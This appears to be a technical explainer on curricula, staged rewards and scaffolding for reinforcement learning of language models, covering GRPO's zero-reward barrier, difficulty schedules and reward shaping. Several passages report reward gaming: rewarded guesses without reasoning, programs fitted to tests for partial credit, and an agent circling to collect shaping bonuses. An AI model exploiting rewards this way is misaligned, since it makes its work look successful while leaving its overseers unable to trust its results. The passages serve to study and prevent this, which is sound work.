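# Curricula, staged rewards and scaffolding: reaching capabilities that direct training does not

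## Why training directly on a hard task can fail

Curricula, staged rewards and scaffolding are methods for training a machine-learning model to do something it cannot yet do. The simpler alternative is direct training, which gives the model the target task repeatedly and rewards it only for full success. Direct training works well when the model already succeeds occasionally, because training can reinforce the behavior that led to those successes. If the model never succeeds, training has nothing to reinforce, and the model may not improve however long training runs.

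### How a language model learns from its own attempts

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For each one, it gives every possible next token a probability, based on the question and what it has written so far, and then draws one. Researchers call the rule that assigns these probabilities a policy. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and training shifts the token probabilities.

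Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate worked answers. Given a question and its worked answer, training makes each token of that answer more likely. Reinforcement learning needs no worked answer. The model makes its own complete attempts, called rollouts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores each attempt by comparing its final answer with the known one or by running its code against tests. The reward is usually binary, with 1 for a fully correct attempt and 0 for anything else, so an attempt with nine correct steps and a mistake in the tenth gets the same reward as gibberish.

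*DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes SFT and reinforcement learning with one formula. Each update is a sum of pushes towards particular pieces of text, each weighted by a coefficient. In SFT the text comes from outside and the coefficient is always 1, so every example moves the model, but someone must already have a solution to copy. In reinforcement learning the model writes the text itself and the coefficient depends on the reward. This can turn up solutions that nobody has written down, but only if the model writes them.

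Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled attempts is correct. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model with a 5% success rate has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@64 of about 96%. Reinforcement learning most readily helps such a model by raising its pass@1 toward its pass@64. Whether it can also add abilities that the model lacked before is disputed.

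### When every attempt in a group fails

*DeepSeekMath* also introduced the algorithm behind much of this research, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, GRPO samples a group of rollouts and compares them with one another. The score that counts is a rollout's advantage:

advantage = (the rollout's reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

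If one rollout in a group of 16 succeeds, the mean reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the success has an advantage of about +3.9 and each of the fifteen failures has one of about −0.26. The update multiplies each rollout's advantage by the gradient of its log-probability, then averages the results. Each gradient is the direction of change that would make that rollout more likely, so the update pushes the model towards the success and slightly away from each failure.

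If all 16 rollouts fail, every reward is 0 and so is the mean, which makes the numerator 0 for every rollout. The standard deviation is also 0, so the formula is undefined. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the usual practice and sets the advantage to 0, while Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, add a small constant to the denominator, which gives the same result. Each rollout's gradient is then multiplied by 0, so the gradients sum to 0 regardless of what the rollouts contained.

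The same cancellation happens when all 16 succeed, but does less harm. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the general case. With *k* successes in a group of *G*, the size of the update is proportional to √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*, which is largest when half the attempts succeed and zero when all or none do. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the group produces no update with probability *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*. They calculate that on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, 44% of groups of eight would produce no update because all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail.

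When all rollouts on a problem score alike, the reward contributes no gradient, but the parameters may still move a little. Many GRPO set-ups include a KL penalty, which holds the model close to a reference copy of itself and does not depend on the reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that this penalty dominated the update on such problems, so any movement is not towards solving them.

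Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, call this state the zero-reward barrier and test it with a path-finding puzzle on a star-shaped graph with ten branches, each ten nodes long. Given a list of connections, the model must write out the path from the centre to a named end point. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with a plain GRPO variant and with three methods that should do better when rewards are scarce. One gives credit to individual steps, one rewards progress towards the answer, and one encourages at least one success among several varied attempts. All four ended at zero. On a smaller star (three branches, three nodes each), where the untrained model already succeeded about 20% of the time, all four learned the task. With five attempts per group, a 20% success rate means that about two groups in three contain a success.

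The method with step-by-step credit failed because it estimates the value of a step by sampling continuations from before and after it and comparing how often they succeed. If no continuation ever succeeds, every step gets a value of zero, and the supposedly dense reward provides no more signal than the binary one. The experiment used a small model on one artificial puzzle, and Prakash and Buvanesh leave open how far the result extends to mathematics or code. But the formula would give the same zero values on any task where no sampled continuation succeeds.

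In ordinary training runs, only some questions are out of reach. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tracked the share of problems on which every rollout failed, across the checkpoints of two GRPO variants, and found that performance was lower when this share was higher (a correlation of −0.86). This is weaker evidence of a barrier than the correlation suggests, because a worse model will fail more problems whatever made it worse. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of lessons from running such training, recommends logging the share of unanimous groups from the first step, since learning can stop while the other charts still look normal.

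Successful runs tend to start with a model that already solves the task some of the time. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without any supervised fine-tuning beforehand. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Roughly one attempt in six was therefore already correct before reinforcement learning began.

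### A task with ten steps

Suppose a task has ten steps, the model gets each step right 30% of the time, independently of the others, and the checker scores only the final result. The model then completes the whole task with probability 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million. With 16 rollouts per visit to the question, about one visit in 10,600 contains a success. In the other visits every rollout fails, which produces a silent group.

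For a sense of scale, the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run lasted 10,400 training steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, which makes about 333,000 groups of rollouts. If every question had been as hard as the ten-step task, only about 31 of those groups would have contained a success. The run also went through its question set only 1.6 times, so any one question would almost certainly have produced no reward.

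This model still gets three steps in ten right on average, and a modest improvement would make successes far more frequent. At 50% per step, one visit in 64 contains a success. At 80%, more than four visits in five do. But a binary reward gives no credit for going from 30% to 50%, so direct training cannot reward the improvement it needs in order to work.

Testing the model beforehand may not show whether direct training can work. Cai and colleagues point out that 256 failures in a row only show, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 1.2%. The true rate could still be 1%, which is high enough for direct training, since a group of 16 attempts would contain a success on about one visit to the task in seven. It could also be 6 in a million, which is too low in practice, or zero, at which direct training cannot succeed.

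### Three reasons for failure

In the ten-step example, the model has every skill the task needs but isn't reliable enough to complete ten steps in a row, so it almost never samples a success. Staged training is best suited to this kind of failure. Anything that raises the chance of a success from one visit in thousands to one in ten or twenty gives GRPO successes to compare with failures, and the ordinary algorithm can take over from there.

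The model may instead be unable to represent or execute the solution. For most of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run, rollouts were limited to 32,768 tokens, so no amount of training under that limit could have produced a 50,000-token solution. The required form of the answer can also be an obstacle. Prakash and Buvanesh note that standard language models struggle to give the right path through a star graph immediately, but can find it if they are allowed to write out their search first. The model may also be too small. DeepSeek reports that its early experiments with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement, although it is unclear from this result alone whether the models lacked the capacity or never happened to produce a correct solution.

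There is better evidence that missing successes are only part of the explanation. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) followed 156 prompts on which a model improved slowly, over five training runs with groups of eight. Every prompt got a usable update in at least one run. The slow prompts averaged 2.14 usable updates per run, against 3.13 for the prompts the model learned, but 35 of the 156 got at least 3.13 and still improved slowly. Something other than a lack of usable updates held those 35 back. It was not necessarily a lack of capacity, but where it was, staging would not help, because an easier version of a task can teach only skills the model is able to acquire and does not lengthen the rollout or enlarge the network.

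Direct training can also fail when the behaviour that leads to the solution lowers reward at first. Suppose a model can answer a certain kind of question in two ways. It can guess from the look of the question, which is right 20% of the time, or it can work the problem through, which is right only 5% of the time because it still makes slips, but would reach 90% with practice. If a group contains eight attempts of each sort, the guesses will on average score above the group's mean and the worked attempts below it, so GRPO makes guessing more common and working less common. The few worked attempts that succeed push the other way, so the outcome depends on whether the model gets good enough at working problems through before it stops doing so. These groups contain both successes and failures, so they do produce a gradient, but on average it points away from the better solution.

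There is little direct evidence for such a race, but *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* comes close to providing some. In one experiment, a model trained on a single problem at a time, including some problems it had failed in all eight initial attempts. Training on some of these hard problems improved its general performance, while training on others damaged it, occasionally to below its starting level. The researchers read the rewarded answers behind the damage and found shortcuts. On one geometry problem, the model had written the correct answer, 40, with no reasoning. GRPO gives its largest advantages to rare successes, so a lucky guess on a hard problem is reinforced most strongly. Staging could help here too, but only if it makes the good method earn reward early. An easier task that a shortcut can also solve would make things worse.

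### Four ways round

The idea of working up to a hard task is far older than language models. The psychologist B. F. Skinner taught animals complicated acts by rewarding closer and closer approximations to them, which he called shaping. In a 1993 paper on "the importance of starting small", Jeffrey Elman trained a simple neural network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial grammar. The network failed when trained on complex sentences from the start but succeeded when simple ones came first. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues named the practice curriculum learning in 2009 and tested it on shape recognition and on language modelling with a growing vocabulary. Both papers' networks learned from supplied answers, so even the hardest example gave them an error to correct. A good order made their learning faster or the end result better, whereas under a binary reward it can determine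 whether a model learns at all.

The routes differ in what they change, and the ten-step task shows how much each could buy.

A task curriculum adds easier tasks that lead up to the target. A five-step version of the example would produce a success on one visit in 26, although what the model learns must still carry over to ten steps. A staged reward gives credit for partial progress at first and only for the full goal later. If it began by rewarding the first step alone, more than 99% of groups would contain both rewarded and unrewarded rollouts. Scaffolding gives the model a hint or part of the solution and later takes it away. With seven of the ten steps already in place, about one visit in three would produce a success. Relaxation temporarily weakens some part of the training, such as a penalty on long answers, so that a habit like working a problem through can last until the model is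 good enough at it for the habit to increase its reward.

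## Adding easier tasks and choosing their order

Prakash and Buvanesh's small model had scored zero with four different methods. It learned to solve the hard graphs after they changed its training data, without changing the algorithm. Half the graphs in the new training set were still the hard ones, with ten branches of ten nodes, and the other half had five branches of five nodes.

The untrained model could already solve some of the smaller graphs, so it earned reward on them from the start. Doing well on them requires following a branch to its end, returning to the centre if the end is the wrong node, and trying another branch. The same method solves bigger graphs. A model trained only on five-by-five graphs solved about 65% of the ten-by-ten ones, while a model trained on the mixture solved about 85%. Most of the gain seems to have come from applying the same method to the bigger graphs,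 and the rest from practice on the hard graphs.

Prakash and Buvanesh also used these two successful models to grade the original model's partial solutions, giving it credit for steps that made success more likely. Between 50% and 60% of steps earned a non-zero score, but the original model still failed, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters. They suspect that the graders solved the puzzle in a way too different from anything the original model did. A reward signal was therefore not enough. The easier graphs rewarded the model for something it could already do and could build on.

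### Which easier tasks help

Not every easier graph worked. In one run the added graphs had two branches of five nodes, and in another they had five branches of two nodes. Both times the training reward levelled off near 0.5, the reward for solving all of the easy half of the mixture and none of the hard half.

The models' written reasoning shows why. After practice on two-branch graphs, the model often explored two branches of a hard graph and then gave an answer. On graphs with two-node branches, it could find the answer by looking up a single connection in the list, and it showed no sign of backtracking when the graphs got harder. Both strategies solved the easy tasks without bringing the model closer to solving the hard one.

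It would be much harder to tell in advance which mathematics or programming tasks teach the right method, though it may be obvious in hindsight for star graphs. Prakash and Buvanesh therefore tried an equal mix of all four kinds of graph, in no particular order. The training reward rose to 1.0 and the model solved hard graphs it had not seen before. The unhelpful graphs did no lasting harm when the helpful ones were included. Prakash and Buvanesh advise including every available difficulty, but they tested this with one model on one puzzle and did not try other proportions.

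Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, found much the same with multiplication, where the number of digits sets the difficulty. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on products of two 5-digit numbers, and its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 updates. When they trained it instead on a random mixture of 3-digit to 9-digit problems, it learned the shorter ones first and then each longer length in turn. This order came from the model's success rate, since it could learn only from problems that it sometimes solved.

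Practice on short problems can raise a model's success rate on longer ones. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 5-step problem 59% of the time but a 40-step problem only 1.5% of the time. If practice on short problems raises its reliability to 98% per step, it completes 40-step problems 45% of the time, even though it has not yet learned anything from a problem of that length.

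This depends on having intermediate levels of difficulty, so mixing in every available task can still fail if the gaps between them are too wide. When Huang and colleagues trained on a mixture of only 3-, 6- and 9-digit problems, accuracy on the 9-digit problems stayed at zero. They saw the same effect in a toy model with a single trainable attention layer. It learned a mixture of 5-, 15- and 45-step problems in order of length, but with only 5- and 35-step problems, its performance on the 35-step ones stayed near zero.

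The difficulty at which direct training fails also depends on the model. The larger Qwen3-4B-Base learned 4-, 5- and 6-digit multiplication when trained on each length alone, so it did not need easier problems to learn the 5-digit ones.

### Fading out the easy tasks

A traditional curriculum puts easy tasks before hard ones, which a mixture need not do. Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested both the choice of tasks and their timing in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*. They used Blocksworld (planning how to rearrange stacks of blocks), Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target) and MATH (competition problems), and divided the training problems for each into trivial, easy, medium and hard.

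On Blocksworld, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct learned to solve hard problems only when the training mixture included the easiest level, trivial problems. Before training, it solved 4% of the trivial test problems and none at any other level. After training on hard problems alone, it solved none at any level, and adding medium problems did not help. When easy problems were added too, it solved 55.5% of the easy test problems but still no hard ones. Adding trivial problems to that mixture raised its score on hard problems to 21.1%.

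On Countdown, by contrast, training on hard problems alone raised the model's success rate on them from 0.1% to 18.1%, the same score it reached with the full mixture. The initial 0.1% was apparently enough for direct training to make progress.

Parashar and colleagues then kept all four levels and varied the schedule. Balanced sampling draws equally from every level throughout training, while a traditional curriculum trains on one level at a time. Their own method, E2H (easy to hard) Reasoner, changes the proportions gradually. In the cosine version, one of two, trivial problems fall from half of the samples to none, while hard problems rise from none to half.

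In the Gaussian version, a bell curve slides along the levels, which have positions *k* = 0 for trivial to 3 for hard. After a fraction *u* of the run, each level's share is proportional to

exp(−(*k* − 3*u*^β)² ÷ 2σ²)

The centre of the curve is at 3*u*^β, so a small β moves it quickly. With β = 0.25, it reaches the easy level after about 1% of the run and the medium level after 20%. A small σ concentrates training on the levels nearest the centre. These are the resulting scores on hard problems:

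| Training of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Blocksworld, hard (%) | Countdown, hard (%) | MATH, hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.1 | 17.6 |
| Hard problems only | 0.0 | 18.1 | 38.2 |
| Balanced | 26.3 | 18.1 | 46.3 |
| One level at a time | 5.8 | 31.5 | 46.7 |
| Cosine | 0.0 | 15.8 | 47.6 |
| Gaussian, β = 0.25, σ = 0.75 | 32.9 | 18.9 | 47.9 |
| Gaussian, β = 0.5, σ = 0.5 | 10.5 | 41.0 | 48.7 |
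| Gaussian, β = 0.75, σ = 0.25 | 2.0 | 17.1 | 46.7 |

Parashar and colleagues conclude that easy tasks matter early on but training has to fade them out. A model gets reward on easy tasks so readily that it can settle into short or formulaic answers that fail on harder tasks. The Blocksworld column supports this conclusion. The cosine run solved every trivial and easy problem but only 15.5% of medium ones and no hard ones, while the schedule that moved on from the easy levels fastest did best.

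Averaged over a whole run, the cosine schedule gives each level a quarter of the samples, as balanced sampling does. For runs of equal length, the two differ only in when they present each level, so on Blocksworld, putting the easy problems first hurt performance.

The case for E2H's own schedule is weaker. Its headline scores are the best of three Gaussian settings, and someone starting on a new task would not know which to pick. The best setting for Blocksworld barely beat balanced sampling on Countdown, and the best one for Countdown scored less than half as much as balanced sampling on Blocksworld. Balanced sampling also scored 26.3% on hard Blocksworld problems in one of the paper's comparisons and 21.1% in another, a 5.2-point difference that is nearly as large as the best E2H run's 6.6-point lead.

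Parashar and colleagues also argue theoretically that a curriculum needs fewer samples than direct training. Suppose the final, hard stage of a curriculum takes *M* samples, and learning the hard task directly takes *m* times as many. The curriculum needs fewer samples overall if its earlier stages together take fewer than (*m* − 1)*M*. In their example, with three stages and *m* = 1.8, the earlier stages take about 0.77*M*, so the curriculum needs about 1.77*M* samples and direct training needs 1.8*M*. But they assume the value of *m*, which measures how much the earlier stages help. If those stages did not help at all, *m* would be 1 and the curriculum would always need more samples. Their guarantee also allows for an extra error that grows with the difference between the earlier tasks and the final one.

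### Whether order matters

The most direct test of ordering tasks by difficulty found no benefit. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, 2026) trained six models, with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters, on two kinds of arithmetic word problem and on puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie. They compared five schedules with the same number of updates: uniform sampling, one level at a time from easy to hard, the same in reverse, and two that gradually added levels, starting from the easiest or the hardest. They tested the models on problems harder than any in training.

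No schedule consistently beat uniform sampling, whether the models learned by GRPO or by imitating worked solutions. For example, Llama 3.2 1B trained on one kind of word problem, with solutions of one to five steps. GRPO raised its accuracy on problems of 11 steps or more from 3% to 27% with uniform sampling and to 28% with an easy-to-hard order. Mordig and colleagues tested only fixed schedules and did not measure whether a curriculum reached the same accuracy sooner.

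Xiaoxia Wu, Ethan Dyer and Behnam Neyshabur had reported a similar result in 2021. In *When Do Curricula Work?*, they found that no ordering reliably beat a random one. Their networks learned from labelled examples, so their experiments could not have shown a benefit that arises only when rewards are scarce.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, found that training in stages could work less well than training on a random mixture of tasks. They built a model of 107 million parameters from scratch and used GRPO to train it on logic puzzles, with 220,000 tasks in every schedule. The random mixture did better overall than three stages from easy to hard, and three stages did better than six. The staged schedules did help with the harder puzzles, but the model did worse elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues think that each change of stage makes the model forget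 some of what it has learned and use part of its training budget to adjust. They add that several studies reporting gains from curricula, including E2H, did not hold the total budget fixed. Their own comparison used only one training run per schedule and a very small model.

Other results are mixed. *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (2026) reports that a curriculum did best on Sudoku, a mixed schedule on synthetic maths problems, and a random one on code. In *Ladders of Thought* (2026), an easy-to-hard order beat random sampling, and a hard-to-easy order did worst.

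Easy tasks may help mainly by supplying reward, which would reconcile these findings. Once the mixture includes them and the model sometimes succeeds at every difficulty level, the order of tasks should matter little. This is an inference, since the experiments used different models and tasks.

The models in Mordig and colleagues' word-problem experiments could usually solve some problems from the start. Even at the hardest training level of the second kind of problem, Llama 3.2 1B began with 4% accuracy, at which about half of all groups of 16 attempts contain a success. Uniform sampling also included the easy problems, so every comparison tested the effect of their order but not the effect of including them. The MATH results fit the same explanation. The untrained model solved 17.6% of hard problems, and all six schedules that included every level then ended between 46.3% and 48.7%.

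The Blocksworld results only partly fit this inference. Training failed without the easiest problems, as predicted, but even with all four levels present, the score on hard problems ranged from 0% to 32.9% depending on the schedule. The model did not yet succeed at every level, and it could get stuck on the easy problems before it learned to.

The Countdown results are the hardest to interpret. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct did better on hard problems when training on one level at a time (31.5%) than with balanced sampling (18.1%), but Llama 3.2 3B Instruct did much worse (11.2% against 47.9%). Task order can clearly make a large difference when success is very rare at first, but the same order can help one model and hurt another.

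The inference holds best where the model already succeeds occasionally at every level. Where the model never succeeds at some levels, a random mixture that includes easy tasks looks like the safest starting point, because it keeps a source of reward throughout training and never trains on easy tasks alone long enough for a shortcut to become the model's only strategy. Another schedule may still work better for a given model and task.

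### Choosing tasks by success rate

Training on a random mixture of tasks wastes effort because, at any moment, some tasks are already too easy to teach the model much and others are still too hard. Adaptive selection is meant to avoid both by choosing tasks based on how often the model succeeds.

For a binary reward and a success rate *p*, the variance of the reward is *p*(1 − *p*). This is largest at *p* = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and only about 0.01 at *p* = 0.01. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, connect this to GRPO. They show that the average size of a rollout's advantage, ignoring its sign, is

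2√(*p*(1 − *p*))

The formula gives 1 at a success rate of 50% and about 0.2 at 1%. It assumes that a group's average reward equals the true success rate, which is roughly right only for large groups. In groups of 16, about 85% of visits to a problem with a 1% success rate produce no success, so the average value for that problem is about 0.07 instead of 0.2.

Their method, Self-Evolving Curriculum (SEC), treats the choice of task as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines: a gambler has to find out which machine pays best while still playing. Here each level of difficulty is a machine, and its payout is the average absolute advantage on problems from that level. After each training step, SEC updates a level's score *Q* with the latest payout *r*:

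new *Q* = α*r* + (1 − α) × old *Q*

SEC then samples each level with probability proportional to exp(*Q*/τ), where τ controls how strongly it favours the best-scoring levels. As the model masters a level, the advantages there shrink and sampling shifts towards harder problems. If every attempt at a level fails, the advantages there are zero, so SEC has no basis for favouring that level until practice on others has made some successes possible.

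Chen and colleagues compared SEC with random sampling and with a fixed easy-to-hard order, using Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. On three kinds of puzzle, they held back the hardest level for testing. SEC scored highest in four of the six combinations of model and puzzle, and random sampling in the other two. The fixed order scored below random sampling in four combinations. A hard-to-easy order did badly on Countdown.

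Chen and colleagues also report a relative improvement of up to 33% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. The smaller model's score rose from 7.5% to 10%, a gain of less than one problem out of 30.

Two other groups have since used SEC as a baseline for their own methods. Parashar and colleagues found that it beat balanced sampling on hard MATH problems with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct (48.6% against 46.3%), but did worse on Blocksworld (13.8% against 21.1%) and about the same on Countdown. They suggest that a model that is right only half the time on an easier level may not have learned enough to move on to the next. In *Frontier Learning*, Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026) measured 40.1% for SEC on Countdown and 44.2% for uniform sampling, but the scores varied too much between runs to show a real difference. Researchers may tune a rival method less carefully than their own, and Parashar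 and colleagues note that SEC needs careful tuning, but its advantage over random sampling still does not look dependable.

### Making new tasks during training

Adaptive selection can only choose from an existing set of tasks. Faro and colleagues argue that this is often the real limit, because an improving model eventually learns all it can from a fixed set. Their method, Frontier Learning, therefore keeps making new problems.

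It needs a program that can generate problems from a list of settings. For Countdown, the settings include how many numbers the model gets, how large they are and which operations it may use. Each combination of settings is a level. Frontier Learning keeps a store of levels and gives each one a score based on what Faro and colleagues call regret. For a single problem, this is

regret = (1 if any attempt succeeds, otherwise 0) − the share of attempts that succeed

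Regret is 0 for problems that the model always solves or never solves. With 16 attempts, it is highest, at 15/16, when exactly one succeeds. Reward variance is highest for problems that the model solves half the time, but regret is highest for harder ones. In groups of 16, average regret peaks at a success rate of about 17%.

At each step, the method mostly picks levels with high average regret. It often changes one setting of a chosen level to make a similar new one, and it sometimes tries a level at random. It changes levels most often when the model's success rate on their problems is not close to 0% or 100%, so new levels tend to be near the limit of what the model can do. It can also make easier levels from ones that are too hard, though it tries this less often.

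The clearest result comes from the Dice task, in which the model must calculate the exact probability of an outcome when rolling several dice. After 500 steps with Qwen3-4B-Base, Frontier Learning reached 71.8%, averaged over four runs. SEC, the best of the standard alternatives, reached 33.3%, and uniform sampling from a fixed set of levels reached 31.9%. The alternatives stopped improving after 100 to 200 steps. On the levels that Faro and colleagues class as hard, Frontier Learning scored 72.6%, while the alternatives all scored below 5.5%.

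Removing parts of the method showed which ones mattered. Choosing by regret from a fixed set of levels gave 31.2%, no better than uniform sampling. Adding new levels at random raised this to only 33.5%, while adding levels made by slightly changing existing ones raised it to 62.5%. Evidently the new problems had to be close to ones the model could partly solve, not just new. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that wide gaps between levels stop progress.

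The advantage was smaller in shorter runs. After 200 steps on Countdown, Frontier Learning scored 50.9% and the best alternative 44.7%. On decimal arithmetic, it did better than the other methods on the easy and medium levels, but all the methods were about equal on the hard ones. It also works only on tasks that have a problem generator.

A system can instead write its own variants of a problem it cannot solve. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Nature* in 2025, does this for mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. When a problem is too hard, AlphaProof generates many variants, including simpler versions, and continues its reinforcement learning on them before returning to the original. DeepMind calls this test-time reinforcement learning because the training happens after the system receives the problem.

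LADDER, which Toby Simonds and Akira Yoshiyama introduced in 2025, applies a similar idea to integrals. A language model writes easier versions of an integral, then easier versions of those, until it reaches some it can solve. A program checks its answers numerically, so nobody has to supply worked solutions. The model then trains on the resulting problems by reinforcement learning.

Both systems work in areas where a program can check an answer to a problem that no person has seen. Such checks are much harder to build for essays or scientific hypotheses. Even with a reliable checker, the system can write variants that are easier because they leave out what the model needs to learn, as the two-branch star graphs did. Writing many variants at different levels of difficulty reduces this risk because only some of them have to teach the right method, which is also why the mixture of all four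 star graphs worked.

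## Rewarding partial progress before the full goal

A staged reward keeps the tasks the same, so nobody has to find suitable easier ones. It changes what earns credit, so attempts that all fail can still score differently. The danger is that partial credit may be easier to earn than the goal is to reach, and a model that learns to do whatever earns reward may then learn to collect partial credit without reaching the goal.

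### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which bonuses a designer can add without changing the best way to behave. They considered an agent that moves from state to state and earns a reward for each move. A state is everything that matters about the current situation, such as the agent's position and what it is carrying. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which is usually higher for states nearer the goal. A move from *s* to *s*′ then earns an extra

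F = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 1, the bonus is simply the rise in potential, and a move that lowers the potential costs as much as the opposite move would earn. Over a path from *s*₀ to *s*ₙ, the bonuses add up to

[Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + [Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … + [Φ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*ₙ₋₁)] = Φ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀)

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. With a discount, the bonus for the move made after *t* earlier moves is multiplied by γ^*t*, and the sum is γ^*n*Φ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀). If the potential is zero wherever the task ends, this leaves −Φ(*s*₀), which the agent cannot affect. Every policy therefore gets the same total bonus, so the bonus does not change which policy is best.

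The same is true of each decision. Let Q(*s*, *a*) be the most reward the agent can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. Adding the bonus turns this into Q(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*). Φ(*s*) is the same for every action in that state, so the actions' ranking does not change. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, points out that a similar identity holds for every policy. A policy that is nearly optimal with the bonus is therefore nearly optimal without it.

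Klassen also gives an example of a bonus that does not cancel. A cyclist has to ride through four positions in a row to reach a goal worth 100 points, and loses 1 point on each move before the last. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. The cyclist now earns 2 points for riding forward one position and loses 1 for riding back, so each trip forward and back earns 1 point. The cyclist can always earn more by making another of these trips before going to the goal.

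With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions, the cyclist still earns an extra 3 points for riding forward but now loses an extra 3 for riding back. The cyclist loses 2 points per lap, the same as before anyone added a bonus. Klassen also gives the goal a potential of 9, so every route from the first position to the goal, however indirect, earns 9 bonus points in total.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) describe the same problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, where they trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they say they first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal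 and lost nothing on the rest.

Ng and colleagues traced several known failures of this kind to bonuses that are not differences of potential. They also proved that if the designer does not know how the environment responds to actions, a difference of potential is the only kind of added bonus that is certain to leave the best policy unchanged. The intuition for the undiscounted case is that the bonuses around any closed loop must add up to zero (Brown University lecture slides, 2024).

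The theorem leaves the designer free to choose the potential. The ideal choice would be the most reward the agent could still earn from each state, because the bonus would then show at once whether a move was a mistake. Nobody knows these values before solving the task, but a rough estimate may do. In one of the 1999 experiments, an agent had to collect four numbered flags on a grid in order and then reach a goal. With *n* flags collected and an estimate *t* of the number of moves needed to reach the goal directly, the potential was

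Φ = −(5 − *n* − 0.5) × *t* ÷ 5

Each flag raised the potential by *t*/5. This rewards the agent for reaching a milestone, but the agent cannot collect the reward repeatedly by going in circles.

A safe bonus may not be useful. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common algorithms, adding a potential-based bonus has the same effect as using the potentials as the learner's initial estimates of value. The bonus gives the learner a better first guess, which it must still improve through training. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that, in a test on a humanoid robot, potential-based bonuses made learning only marginally faster than ordinary ones, although the results were much less sensitive to the size of the bonuses.

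### Why language models need a riskier bonus

Potential-based bonuses don't help GRPO in its usual form, where each rollout gets a single score, because of the same property that makes them safe. All the rollouts in a group start from the same question, so if the potential is zero at the end, they all receive the same total bonus, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's mean. Sixteen failed rollouts still have equal scores and produce no update. A method that scores individual steps can use such a bonus, but one that compares only whole attempts needs credit that differs between failures.

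That credit has to remain when the attempt is over, so it changes the model's training objective. In programming, the obvious choice is the share of tests that a program passes. The model cannot collect this credit repeatedly, because the checker grades only one final program per attempt. But the credit can still favour the wrong policy. Suppose one policy always writes programs that pass nine tests out of ten, while another writes a perfect program half the time and one that passes no tests otherwise. Their average rewards are 0.9 and 0.5 with test-case credit, but 0 and 0.5 with a binary reward for passing every test.

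*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) describes how rewarding a program for the share of tests it passes can go wrong. Brute-force programs, or programs fitted to the particular tests, can pass a large share of them, while a program that needs only one small fix may score badly. A sound algorithm that prints its answer in the wrong format could fail every test.

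Another difficulty is that some tests are much easier to pass than others. If eight tests out of ten use trivial inputs, a program that handles only those scores 0.8. *Beyond Binary* (2026) therefore gives each test its own weight and sets the reward to the total weight of the tests passed. When all the weights are equal, this reduces to the ordinary pass rate.

Partial credit can start even before a program passes its first test. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses this scale:

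| What the program achieves | Reward |
|---|---|
| Has a syntax error or cannot run | 0 |
| Has valid syntax | 0.2 |
| Runs without crashing | 0.4 |
| Prints something | 0.6 |
| Passes some or all tests | 0.6 + 0.4 × the share passed |

A scale like this can distinguish between failures when most of a model's programs crash or print nothing. But once the programs run, they already earn most of the reward. A program that prints a single arbitrary word earns 0.6, and one that passes half the tests earns only 0.2 more. So this kind of partial credit is easiest to justify as a temporary measure.

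### Test-case credit first, full success later

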